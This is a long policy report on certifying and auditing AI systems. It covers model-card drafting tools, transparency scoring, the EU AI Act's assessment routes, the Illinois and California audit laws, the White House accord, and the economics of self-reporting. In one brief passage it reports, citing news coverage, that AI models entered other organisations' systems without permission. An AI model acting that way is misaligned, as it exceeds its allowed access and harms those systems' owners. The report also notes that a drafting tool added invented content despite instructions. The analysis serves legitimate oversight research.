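The labels that Morik and colleagues call certificates lack most of what certification by an independent body provides. The care-label software has no overall pass mark, so loopy belief propagation gets a label despite a D for reliability and failed tests. If a vendor runs the software on its own computer, the label is a self-report, though other people can repeat the measurements. It would become a certificate if an independent body ran the tests, set minimum grades for a stated use, and withdrew labels that were no longer accurate.

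Users seem to care who issues a label. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed software-generated labels to 16 people, most of whom build or use AI at work. One compared the label to one on a washing machine and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The issuer's credibility was one of the main influences on trust, but the interviewees disagreed about whether developers should be able to certify themselves. Five of them had worked with at least one of the researchers before, and people affected by an AI system's decisions, such as rejected job applicants, might be less trusting.

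### Even energy is an estimate

Software can estimate how much energy a model uses, and a meter can check the estimate. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) plugged a workstation into a cheap energy meter, pointed a camera at the display and ran 50 models. The software estimates were off by up to 40%. CodeCarbon, a popular tool, always gave figures that were too low because it can't detect the power used by cooling and some other parts. A simpler calculator was based on a constant 300 watts, but the machine drew as much as 534.

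Such errors can easily go unnoticed. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, used a formula to estimate energy use from a model's size and the length of its answers. It checked the formula against CodeCarbon in 31 runs, found a median ratio of 0.9 and concluded that the formula had no systematic bias. But if CodeCarbon's readings were too low, the formula's estimates probably were too.

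The energy figures on the care labels also come from software that reads the processor's consumption. An error of 40% could reverse the ranking of two models whose energy use differs by a fifth, especially if their developers tested them on different machines, but it couldn't do so when one method uses 20,000 times as much energy as the other.

### Checking a system every day

Software can also repeat a measurement much more often than an auditor would. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes automated checks on a chatbot that gave regulated advice and answered 12,000 questions a day. The chatbot's team had documented it with IBM's FactSheets and audited it by hand every quarter. The software found all eight problems that the manual audit had confirmed.

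One problem was that the team kept rebuilding the chatbot's library of 84,000 documents without reassessing the system. Over three rebuilds in six weeks, the rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The software detected the first rebuild because the library's digital fingerprint had changed, but nobody updated the FactSheet. Reproducing eight known problems doesn't show how many others both audits missed. Still, software is very well suited to detecting changes since the last check.

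*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) goes further by proposing a program called the Inspector, which would check at any moment whether a system complies with the law. If it found a fault, a second program, the Mechanic, would try to repair the system and then have the Inspector test it again. This could work well for a simple fault, such as a missing log. It is riskier for a statistical test of fairness, because a model that is repeatedly adjusted and retested might pass by chance, as it might if the triage test were repeated.

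### Letting a language model write the card

Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tested MCGenie, a tool that drafts a model card from files the developer already has. For each of 48 popular models on Hugging Face, they removed the existing card and gave the remaining files, along with any research paper about the model, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had to fill in a standard template using only this material, cite a source for every statement, and write "Insufficient information" where the material didn't contain the answer. The files for 22 models were too long, so the researchers summarised or removed some of those files.

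Language models also judged whether the drafts were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each section with the source files, and GPT-5 settled their disagreements. By this test, 26 of the 48 cards (54%) contained no errors, and the other 22 had one to three faulty sections each. Across all 48 cards, about 2% of sections were faulty. A reader looking up one fact would therefore usually get a correct answer, but a developer who published a draft without checking it would have a nearly even chance of publishing a mistake.

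These figures are rough. The jury may have missed errors, because Gemini was checking its own drafts and a section counted as wrong only if two models flagged it. Some of the flagged errors may also not be real, since nobody checked them by hand and at least two arose because the jury hadn't received the cited file. The jury looked only for false or unsupported statements, so a card could pass even if it left out the most important fact in the files.

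About 60% of the errors were mismatches between the card and the cited file, usually a wrong number such as the size of a data set. About another 23% were guesses that MCGenie presented as facts. Some errors came from conflicts between files. For example, the paper on OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper describes input with 80 frequency channels, but the configuration file for one version specifies 128. MCGenie repeated the paper's figure for that version. An engineer who had worked on the model would probably have corrected it.

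Toma and colleagues also tested MCTidy, which only rearranges an existing card to fit the template. It kept a median of 93.8% of the facts on each card, but only 47.9% in the worst case. It also added material, despite instructions not to. A manual check found invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 sections. The fields for intended users and ethical considerations were affected most often, each in 15 of the 48 cards. MCTidy tended to lengthen the list of intended users, and it credited one model with safety practices that the original card didn't mention.

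Buyers may rely on these fields. If a drafting tool adds "employers" to a model's intended users and a supermarket buys the model on that basis, the developer is responsible for a claim it may never have read.

Drafting tools also can't report results from tests that nobody ran. The field for results broken down by combinations of groups was empty in 44 of the 48 original cards and in 41 of the 48 that MCGenie wrote.

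Research papers were the most useful source for MCGenie, a tool that drafts model cards from existing documents. Of the 48 models tested, 26 had a paper, and when the researchers withheld it, MCGenie left the ethics section empty for 18 of those 26. All 48 models were popular and already had long, detailed cards. Models with no card need a drafting tool most, but they probably have fewer documents for it to use.

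### A larger test of drafting

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,541 models and datasets. Each has a research paper, a code repository description, a Hugging Face page and a reference card that serves as the answer key. To produce the cards, one language model picked out relevant passages for each field, three small models each wrote a draft, and two larger models each merged the drafts and removed claims the sources didn't support. Two doctoral students rated a sample of these cards at about 4.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for unedited drafts, so the answer key is good but imperfect.

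Ten models, two of which had helped to produce the answer key, then had to write each card from the paper alone. Three language models judged a sample of 500 for qualities such as faithfulness and usefulness. Separately, the researchers counted how many of the reference card's fields each model had filled in. Here are five of the ten:

| Model | Quality of model cards (out of 5) | Model-card fields filled in | Quality of dataset cards (out of 5) | Dataset-card fields filled in |
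|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 79% | 4.30 | 70% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 22% | 4.06 | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.00 | 18% | 3.76 | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.94 | 73% | 3.72 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.38 | 49% | 3.06 | 39% |

Even the most thorough model left out 21% of the model-card fields. GPT-5-Mini had the second-best quality score but filled in only 22% of the fields, so a buyer who saw only that score wouldn't realise how much was missing. On average, the ten models filled in more than 70% of explicit fields, such as model details and performance results, but fewer than half of those on ethics and maintenance.

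Zhang and colleagues attribute the gaps to the models' difficulty finding facts scattered through long documents. They base this on the finding that giving the best model all three sources, instead of only the paper, barely changed its quality ratings. But they didn't report how many fields the model filled in, so the result is weak evidence about what was missing, and papers may often lack the information.

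Qwen's lead also calls for some caution because the same Qwen model had picked the passages for the reference cards, and a larger Qwen model was one of the judges. The judges often disagreed, and one of them showed no significant correlation with one of the two human raters. Both drafting studies used models that are now about a year old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes and overlook less.

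### Scoring cards that already exist

*AI Transparency Atlas* describes a tool that grades documentation instead of writing it. The tool gives a model up to 100 points, with the most weight on safety.

| Section | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Made-up answers, deception, fairness |
| Critical risk | 20 | Weapons, cyberattacks, child safety |
| Model details | 15 | Version, architecture |
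| Model data | 15 | Training data and how the developer processed it |
| Intended use | 10 | Main uses, unsuitable uses |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | What the model accepts and produces |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware, energy |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | Safeguards |

For each item, the software searches the web for evidence in model cards, technical reports and blog posts. Three language models independently label the evidence as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the software uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

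xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic achieved about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The biggest gap concerned deception. This item is worth four points, so the 50 models could have earned 200 points between them, but they lost 148. They also lost 124 of 200 points for made-up answers and 116 of 200 for child safety.

The weights suit general-purpose chatbots much better than specialised systems. A hiring vendor would lose three points for publishing nothing about fairness, but five for not discussing chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A regulator could fix this by setting different weights for each use.

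Scores also depend heavily on who designs them. xAI scored near the top here but got 14 out of 100 on the 2025 transparency index. The two results may be compatible, because the index gives more weight to factors such as computing power and how people use the models. Still, a company that wanted to advertise its transparency could pick the higher score.

*AI Transparency Atlas* doesn't compare the software's labels with human readers' judgements. Majority voting among three models removes some random errors, but all three can make the same mistake. In *MetaGAI*, the drafting models agreed strongly on ethical considerations, mostly because they had found little evidence and wrote similar filler.

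The most serious limitation is that the tool measures how complete a description is, not whether it is true. The hiring vendor could get full marks for a detailed account of a test that never took place. *AI Transparency Atlas* acknowledges that developers may write for the score, but replies that superficial statements earn less than specific methods and results. That defence is weaker now that language models can produce specific-sounding text with little effort. A vendor can ask one to expand its card until the score goes up, without running any new tests.

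### Tests that a regulator designs and developers run

The hiring vendor's choices of file and measure would matter less if someone else made them. Grabowicz, Byrne and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* that a regulator define standard measures for each high-risk use of AI. Developers would compute them in an internal audit and publish the results in a public registry, where buyers could compare systems that do the same job.

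The proposal also includes automated audits, in which the regulator's computer sends test cases to the developer's system and records its decisions. The developer would know the purpose and structure of the test but not the cases. A system that did well could earn a certificate for the specific measure tested. Developers would pay to run their own systems, and the regulator would pay for the registry and the testing service. Full audits by outsiders would be rare.

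For the hiring model, the regulator could send 2,000 applications for shop jobs and 2,000 for warehouse jobs and calculate both ratios itself, so the vendor could no longer leave out the warehouse jobs. This is much closer to certification than a care label is, because an outsider chooses both the criteria and the cases. But the applications would have to resemble those the supermarket chain receives, or the ratios might not apply to its applicants.

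Test cases are hard to keep secret once they have passed through a developer's computers. Grabowicz and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value when people aim for it. They suggest splitting the test data into two similar sets, one that developers could use for their own audits and one that the regulator would keep on an isolated computer that can't send information out.

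A large gap between a system's scores on public and secret test cases would give the regulator good reason to investigate. Suppose a model gets 95% of 1,000 public cases right but only 88% of 1,000 secret ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.5 percentage points. The developer may have cheated, or may have trained the model on the public cases by accident, which is less serious.

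### What the developer still controls

Automation solves some problems. *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section titles in 100 model cards, with usage information under 97 of them, so a standard format would save readers a lot of searching. A tool instructed to write "Insufficient information" should also produce fewer vague sentences like "the model may show some bias" than a marketing department would.

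But the company still decides what the software receives. The table shows how the hiring vendor could get a flattering result from each kind of tool.

| Tool | What it does for the vendor | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Measures the model | Applies a fixed formula | Supply only the file on shop jobs |
| Drafts the card | Writes the text in a standard format | Keep the warehouse results out of the folder |
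| Scores the card | Judges whether each field is detailed enough | Describe a test that never took place |
| Runs a regulator's test | Uses cases that the vendor hasn't chosen | Connect a different version of the model |

Digital fingerprints like those in the chatbot case would make some of these tricks riskier. If each report included fingerprints of the model and the test file, an outsider could later check whether the supermarket was using the tested version of the model and whether anyone had altered the file after the test. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal whether the file had been incomplete from the start.

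### Why harm is harder to compute than energy

Software can measure a model's energy use with access only to the machine that runs it. To measure accuracy, it also needs cases with correct answers. Measuring harm requires someone to find out what happened to people after the model's decision and estimate what would have happened without it.

The right measure of harm also depends on what the system is used for. Grabowicz and colleagues point out that a gap between groups' selection rates suggests unfairness in hiring. Such a gap may be fair in a programme for patients who need extra care, because people of colour tend to be in worse health than other patients with the same healthcare spending.

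Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in one group need the programme and 300 of 1,000 in another. A model that admits exactly those patients would fail the hiring threshold of 0.80, as does the loan model that predicts repayment perfectly. A model that admitted 250 patients from each group would pass, although at least 50 people in the second group would not get the care they need.

For a self-driving car, the distance it covers without a crash might be a more useful figure. But people drive in all weather, whereas some cars drive themselves only in good conditions, so a simple comparison with human drivers makes the software look better than it is. In all three cases, someone who understands how the system is used has to choose the measure before a program can compute it.

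The necessary data often doesn't exist. The supermarket chain can find out how well its recruits do their jobs, but not how well the 830 women the model rejected for warehouse jobs would have done. To estimate how many good workers the model rejected, the chain would have to hire some of these women anyway or pay someone to assess a sample of them. The vendor's records also don't show whether a rejected woman found another job the next day or was out of work for six months.

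Even with complete data, people can disagree about how to weigh one harm against another. A triage model that marks more patients as urgent will miss fewer emergencies but make some patients wait longer. Software can calculate both effects for every setting, but the hospital still has to choose a setting and take responsibility for it.

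## Which systems does the law send to an outside assessor, and which to self-assessment?

European Union law lets the hiring vendor, and the developers of most other systems it treats as high-risk, assess their own systems. Outside assessors deal mainly with biometric systems and with AI in products that could injure someone. American lawmakers have recently concentrated on the companies that build the most capable models. Illinois will require outside audits of these companies, and six AI companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors. New York City is still unusual in requiring audits of hiring software.

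### Europe's three routes

The AI Act puts most duties on a system's provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. Article 43 determines who assesses the system first. The European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the wording from before July 2026, with a warning that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the article. In that wording, high-risk systems follow one of three routes:

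| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, credit, public benefits, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts | The provider, under Annex VI |
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied official technical standards; otherwise a notified body, under Annex VII |
| AI in products that already have their own safety law, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires |

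A biometric provider that qualifies for self-assessment can still choose to have a notified body examine its quality management system and technical documentation. The provider may pick any notified body, so it could look for a lenient one. But if the customer is an EU institution or a police, immigration or asylum authority, the public authority that supervises products on the market does this assessment instead.

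European standards bodies write the official standards, called "harmonised standards", at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the matching parts of the law. If there is no harmonised standard, the Commission can issue "common specifications" instead. When neither exists, a biometric provider has to use a notified body as an outside assessor. The hiring vendor still assesses itself and has to interpret the law alone.

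The third route depends on whether the AI is a safety component. The 2026 regulation narrowed this term, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the regulation's preamble, software meant only for convenience or efficiency has no safety function. For example, software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would count, but software that sends the lift to the busiest floor probably would not. The provider determines the intended purpose, which gives it some influence over its own classification, but a component whose failure would endanger people or property counts whatever purpose the provider states.

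This route largely no longer applies to machinery. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the EU moved machinery to the group of products that follow their own sector's law, because the two sets of rules might have overlapped. The Commission has until August 2027 to identify other products whose own laws already protect people equally well, and may relax the AI Act's requirements for them.

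The triage model could fall under either route. The Act lists emergency triage of patients as a high-risk use, which would point to self-assessment. But software that guides treatment is usually also a medical device, and a notified body must assess most such devices. An outside assessor would therefore probably check the hospital's model but not the one used on the supermarket's applicants.

### How the hiring vendor would assess itself

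artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out three checks. The hiring vendor would carry them out as follows:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. For instance, it needs procedures for testing each version of the model.
2. It examines its technical documentation and decides whether the model meets the requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other subjects.
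3. It checks that the way it developed the model, and its plan for monitoring the model after sale, match the documentation.

None of these checks involves a new test of the model. If the vendor's documentation covers only shop jobs, Annex VI requires no outside assessor who would ask about warehouse jobs. The underlying requirements should lead the vendor to examine those jobs too, because providers have to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and a vendor that never examined half its applicants has hardly done so. But the vendor also decides whether it has met this requirement. If it does find the ratio of 0.57, it has to judge whether that is acceptable, because the Act sets no minimum.

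European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health, which makes it hard to check whether a model disadvantages a group. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to deployers, so the supermarket chain could use sensitive data to check the model on its own applicants if it can't do the check without it. Applicants can still decline to give their ethnicity, so the missing data that spoiled many of New York's audits could be a problem here too.

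A provider can avoid the assessment if it concludes that its system doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. This resembles the New York rule that lets employers decide whether their software is covered. But the Act's exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and a model that ranks applicants by how well they would do a job almost certainly profiles them.

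### What the vendor must register and what it can keep private

After assessing itself, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on its product and registers the model in an EU database. If a notified body has taken part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark. A CE mark without a number on hiring software is therefore the vendor's own statement of conformity.

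Under the Act's 2024 text, most of the database is public. The hiring model's entry would include:

- the vendor's name and the model's intended purpose
- a short description of its data and how it works
- whether it is still on the market
- the declaration of conformity
- the instructions for use

The instructions are the most useful item because they have to describe the model's accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. A candid vendor would publish the 0.57 there, but a less candid one might leave it out on the grounds that including it wasn't appropriate.

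The vendor keeps the technical documentation, including the test results behind these statements. The supermarket chain doesn't have to register its use of the model, because that duty applies to public bodies, but it does have to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. An applicant could look up the model if she knew its name, but she couldn't check the calculation.

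The authorities can check a vendor's self-assessment. The vendor must keep its documentation for ten years, and the authority that supervises the market can demand it, along with the training and testing data. The authority can also ask for source code if it can't establish compliance any other way, and it can order the vendor to fix the model or withdraw it. Fines for breaking a provider's duties go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. New York's maximum is much lower, at about half a million dollars a year, although even a large fine doesn't deter much if nobody inspects.

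A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but there is an exception for models that keep learning after they are sold. Changes to these models don't require a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one. This avoids repeated reassessment, but it relies on the provider to predict how its model will change. A vendor could document a plan to retrain every month without knowing whether the next version would treat warehouse applicants worse.

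### New dates and missing standards

These rules don't yet apply in full. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the duties for listed systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months to August 2028.

Late standards were one reason for the delay. Only one harmonised standard had come out by October 2026, so most companies still have no agreed way to test whether a system meets requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that a later deadline fixes neither problem.

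Someone who wanted stricter rules could also object to the delay. The 2024 text exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, until their design changes significantly. A later start gives vendors more time to bring systems to market under this exemption. The exemption also gives a vendor with a poor model a reason to avoid significant design changes.

The delay was still probably better than enforcing the original date. Without standards, vendors of hiring systems would have written thousands of self-assessments based on their own differing interpretations of the requirements, and inspectors would have had trouble showing that any assessment was wrong. The extra time will be wasted if the standards aren't ready by December 2027.

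### Illinois requires audits, and California regulates auditors

The Illinois governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. California and New York already required large AI developers to publish safety information and report incidents. Illinois was the first state to add a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

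The act applies to large frontier developers, with a revenue threshold of $500 million. According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), it covers catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, not bias or consumer disclosures. The hiring vendor is therefore outside its scope unless it is also a large frontier developer.

Each covered company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and update it every year. It must also report on new models before deploying them. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the audit provisions, which include rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. By contrast, New York City's Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to give their auditors access to anything in particular.

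The audit examines whether the company complies with the act, and much of that compliance consists of following the company's own framework. A company that promises little will therefore pass more easily than one that promises a lot. The act limits this by specifying which subjects the framework must cover, but an auditor could still confirm that a company had faithfully carried out a weak plan.

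According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but companies don't need an audit until 2028. The extra year should help, because frontier AI auditing is not yet a recognised profession.

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on outside assessment of AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which would assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

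According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups, which will develop the standards for verification organisations. The state is supposed to certify the first of these organisations by January 2028. AB 1405 prohibits anyone who isn't on the registry from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition supports these laws, and its staff testified in favour of third-party auditing during the California hearings.

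As these sources describe them, neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor. Illinois has created demand for audits, and California has begun to decide who is qualified to do them. The two approaches could work well together, because the same few companies operate in both states and an Illinois audit would be more credible if the auditor also met California's standards. AB 1405 also seems to reach beyond frontier models, so someone who audits hiring software in California may have to register too. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how it might license auditors.

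If the new independence standards still let developers choose and pay their auditors, registration will not remove the conflict of interest that Gujarat's certified auditors had.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

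Each company agreed to four layers of checking:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

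Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third commitment, under which an outside auditor determines whether controls are "operating as intended". Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, the auditor could find that a weak control works as designed. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires that they be published.

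The signatories added dates in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to hire an external auditor, form its internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are due to set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. They have set no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet its commitment by hiring an auditor on 31 December and not receive the first report until long afterwards.

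Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, sees a bigger gap. The accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. Her example is an evaluator that helped design the controls it is testing, agrees to a narrow scope, and issues a favourable report. In the four layers, only the undefined word "independent" might rule this out.

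Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, and independent reviews of assessors' work. These would bring more business to established firms like hers, but her criticism is right. The gap also affects evaluators that charge no fee. Anthropic's and OpenAI's existing arrangements with METR might satisfy the third commitment, even though both companies can redact what METR publishes. The accord leaves open whether an assessor working under those terms is independent enough.

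Supporters of the accord can reply that it got six competitors to agree on outside assessment within months of a series of security incidents, and that legislation would have taken longer. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as industry self-regulation but notes that it refers to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive called it "a start", which seems fair if someone eventually defines the terms.

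### The measures compared

The first three rows of the table are parts of the EU's AI Act.

| Measure | Who is covered | Does it bind? | Who may assess | What becomes public | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed systems, such as hiring software | Providers | Yes | The provider itself | For most systems, a database entry with the declaration and instructions | December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | Providers | Yes | The provider if it has applied the standards; otherwise a notified body | For most systems, the same, plus any certificate | December 2027 |
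| AI in regulated products | Providers | Yes | Whoever the product's own law requires | Depends on the product's own law | August 2028 |
| Illinois act | Large frontier developers | Yes | An independent third party | The company's safety framework, and audit results under the act's publication rules | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Verification organisations | Sets up a framework; no duty on developers to use it | Organisations that the state approves | Working groups have yet to settle the procedures | Signed September 2026; first approvals due by January 2028 |
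| California's AB 1405 | Anyone who offers AI audits | Yes, for auditors | Registered auditors | A registry of auditors | Signed September 2026 |
| White House accord | Six companies | No | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator | No promise to publish findings | Companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |

### Powerful models or decisions about individuals?

The American measures mostly apply outside review to the most capable models, while the EU applies it to systems that pose a physical danger or use biometrics. Neither applies it much to systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, though these are among the systems that most directly affect individuals.

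The main reason to start with frontier models is the size of the possible harm. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, no later inspection could undo the damage. Recent events have made the concern less hypothetical. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. There are also few frontier developers, and a state can audit half a dozen companies every year without first training thousands of auditors.

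The EU lets hiring vendors assess themselves for more practical reasons. The Act's preamble says that professional certifiers have mostly worked on product safety and that other systems pose different kinds of risk. The Act therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43 allows the Commission to extend it to the other listed systems later, but the Commission must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

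These are good reasons to phase in outside assessment, but they don't justify all of the EU's choices about where to begin. Providers may self-assess many of the systems that police and migration authorities use, and they register those systems in a section of the database that the public can't see. Yet the people subject to these systems have at least as much at stake as someone whose face a biometric system scans. A person under investigation can't choose to deal with a different agency, and she could lose her liberty because of a mistake.

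Outside assessors are also being sent to the systems that are harder to measure. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very hard to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Both problems are worse for catastrophic risks than for a selection ratio. An auditor with the application file could establish the 0.57 ratio in an afternoon, while a team could spend months on a frontier model without learning whether it would help with an attack. The stakes justify assessing frontier models even imperfectly, but this difference suggests that adding simple outside checks on hiring or credit models would cost little.

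Auditing frontier developers won't indirectly protect job applicants either. Even if the vendor builds its next product on a model whose developer has passed an Illinois audit, nobody will have examined how the product ranks applicants.

A government could instead decide how much review a system needs based on its effect on people, as Canada's federal government does for its own automated decisions. The European Commission could do something similar with its existing power to extend outside assessment. Police and migration systems would be a sensible place to start, because the customer is a public body that can be told to wait for an assessment and the people affected have the fewest ways to protect themselves. The Commission won't have much evidence about how well self-assessment works until some time after December 2027, but it doesn't need that evidence to start building the notified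 bodies' capacity.

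## How can a limited number of outside checks keep many self-reports honest?

Under the EU's rules, the hiring vendor will assess its own model, and an inspector may never ask to see its records. Most taxpayers and many factories also report on themselves and may never be inspected, so economists and regulators have long studied how much checking it takes to keep self-reports honest.

### When does a false report pay?

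Suppose the vendor could earn an extra $200,000 by reporting a ratio of 0.90 when it knows the true figure is 0.57. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit, the lie doesn't pay when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

If the authority has a 2% chance of catching the lie, the penalty has to be more than $10 million, because 2% of $10 million is $200,000. If the chance is 20%, a penalty above $1 million is enough.

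Legislators may prefer larger fines to more inspections because inspectors need salaries, but a fine deters a vendor only up to the amount it can pay. For a vendor with $1 million in assets, a $10 million fine deters no better than a $1 million fine, and the authority still needs a 20% chance of detection. Legal caps on fines also limit deterrence. Under the AI Act's lower cap for small firms, a vendor with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most 3% of it, or €150,000. It could profit from a $200,000 lie even if detection were certain, unless the authority also took the product off the market.

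The chance of detection is also lower than the chance of a check, because checkers miss some false reports. If the authority checks 5% of reports and its checkers notice four-fifths of the false ones they examine, the chance of detection is 4% and the penalty has to exceed $5 million. A cheap way to raise that chance is to require vendors to keep their records and let checkers examine old reports. If the authority draws 5% of vendors at random every year and examines each one's last five reports, a false report could be examined in any of five yearly draws. With perfect checkers, the chance of catching it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and a penalty of about $900,000 would be enough.

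The formula treats the company as a single decision-maker. A sales manager who earns a bonus from a false report and leaves before anyone discovers it may not care about a fine the company will pay. This is a good reason to make a named person sign each report.

### Lower penalties for owning up

An authority has fewer violators to find if some report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to encourage this without weakening deterrence. In the paper, self-reporting means telling an authority about one's own harmful act, which is narrower than publishing a model card.

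Suppose it is illegal to sell a hiring model with a ratio below 0.80, the penalty is $4 million, and the authority catches 5% of violators. A violation then costs a vendor $200,000 on average. If the authority offers a fixed penalty of $199,000 to any vendor that reports its own violation before an inspection begins, reporting becomes slightly cheaper than hiding. Breaking the rule is hardly more attractive than before, because it still costs about $200,000. The authority no longer has to find the vendors that report, and those vendors pay a predictable amount instead of facing a 5% chance of a $4 million penalty.

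The reduced penalty for self-reported violations must be neither too low nor too high. If it were $20,000, vendors would take less care to avoid violations, and if it were $1 million, they would not report them.

Machine learning complicates this in two ways. A vendor can report only the faults it knows about, so a generous offer achieves little if the vendor never tested its model on warehouse jobs. The authority therefore has to make the test compulsory as well. A vendor that reports a fault may also be giving rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, so it would pay any damages on top of the reduced penalty. New York's employers had a similar reason to hide low ratios.

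### What buyers can infer from silence

Buyers can do some of the enforcement themselves if they treat silence as a bad sign. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five vendors know their own ratios of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. If nobody publishes, a buyer will assume that each vendor is average, at 0.75, so the best two vendors gain by publishing. The buyer then knows that the silent vendors average 0.65, so the vendor with 0.75 publishes too. That leaves an average of 0.60, and the vendor with 0.65 publishes. Only the worst vendor is still silent, and the buyer can infer that its ratio is the lowest.

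In practice, developers leave many fields of their model cards blank and still find users, so some of the argument's conditions must fail. It assumes that:

- vendors can stay silent but can't lie
- buyers know that every vendor has the information
- publishing costs little
- buyers notice silence and care about the answer

The second condition is easy to break. Suppose there are five more vendors with the same spread of ratios who have never measured them. After the vendors with 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 publish, the silent group consists of the five that don't know their ratios and the two that know theirs are bad. The group's average is about 0.71, so the vendors with 0.65 and 0.55 do better by staying silent. New York's law let employers hide bad results in a similar way, because an employer with no published audit might not have needed one.

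The last condition can fail even when everyone has measured, because a supermarket chain that is filling its vacancies may not mind a low ratio.

Regulators can supply some of the missing conditions. A compulsory test removes the excuse of not knowing, a standard template makes a blank field obvious, and outside checks make lying riskier. A law requiring buyers to consider the ratio would address their indifference, but only if it were enforced.

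### What fifty checks can find

Suppose 1,000 vendors file reports, 100 of the reports are false, and the authority checks 50 at random. Each checked report has a 90% chance of being honest, so the chance that all 50 are honest is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. The authority therefore has about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one false report, and on average it will find five.

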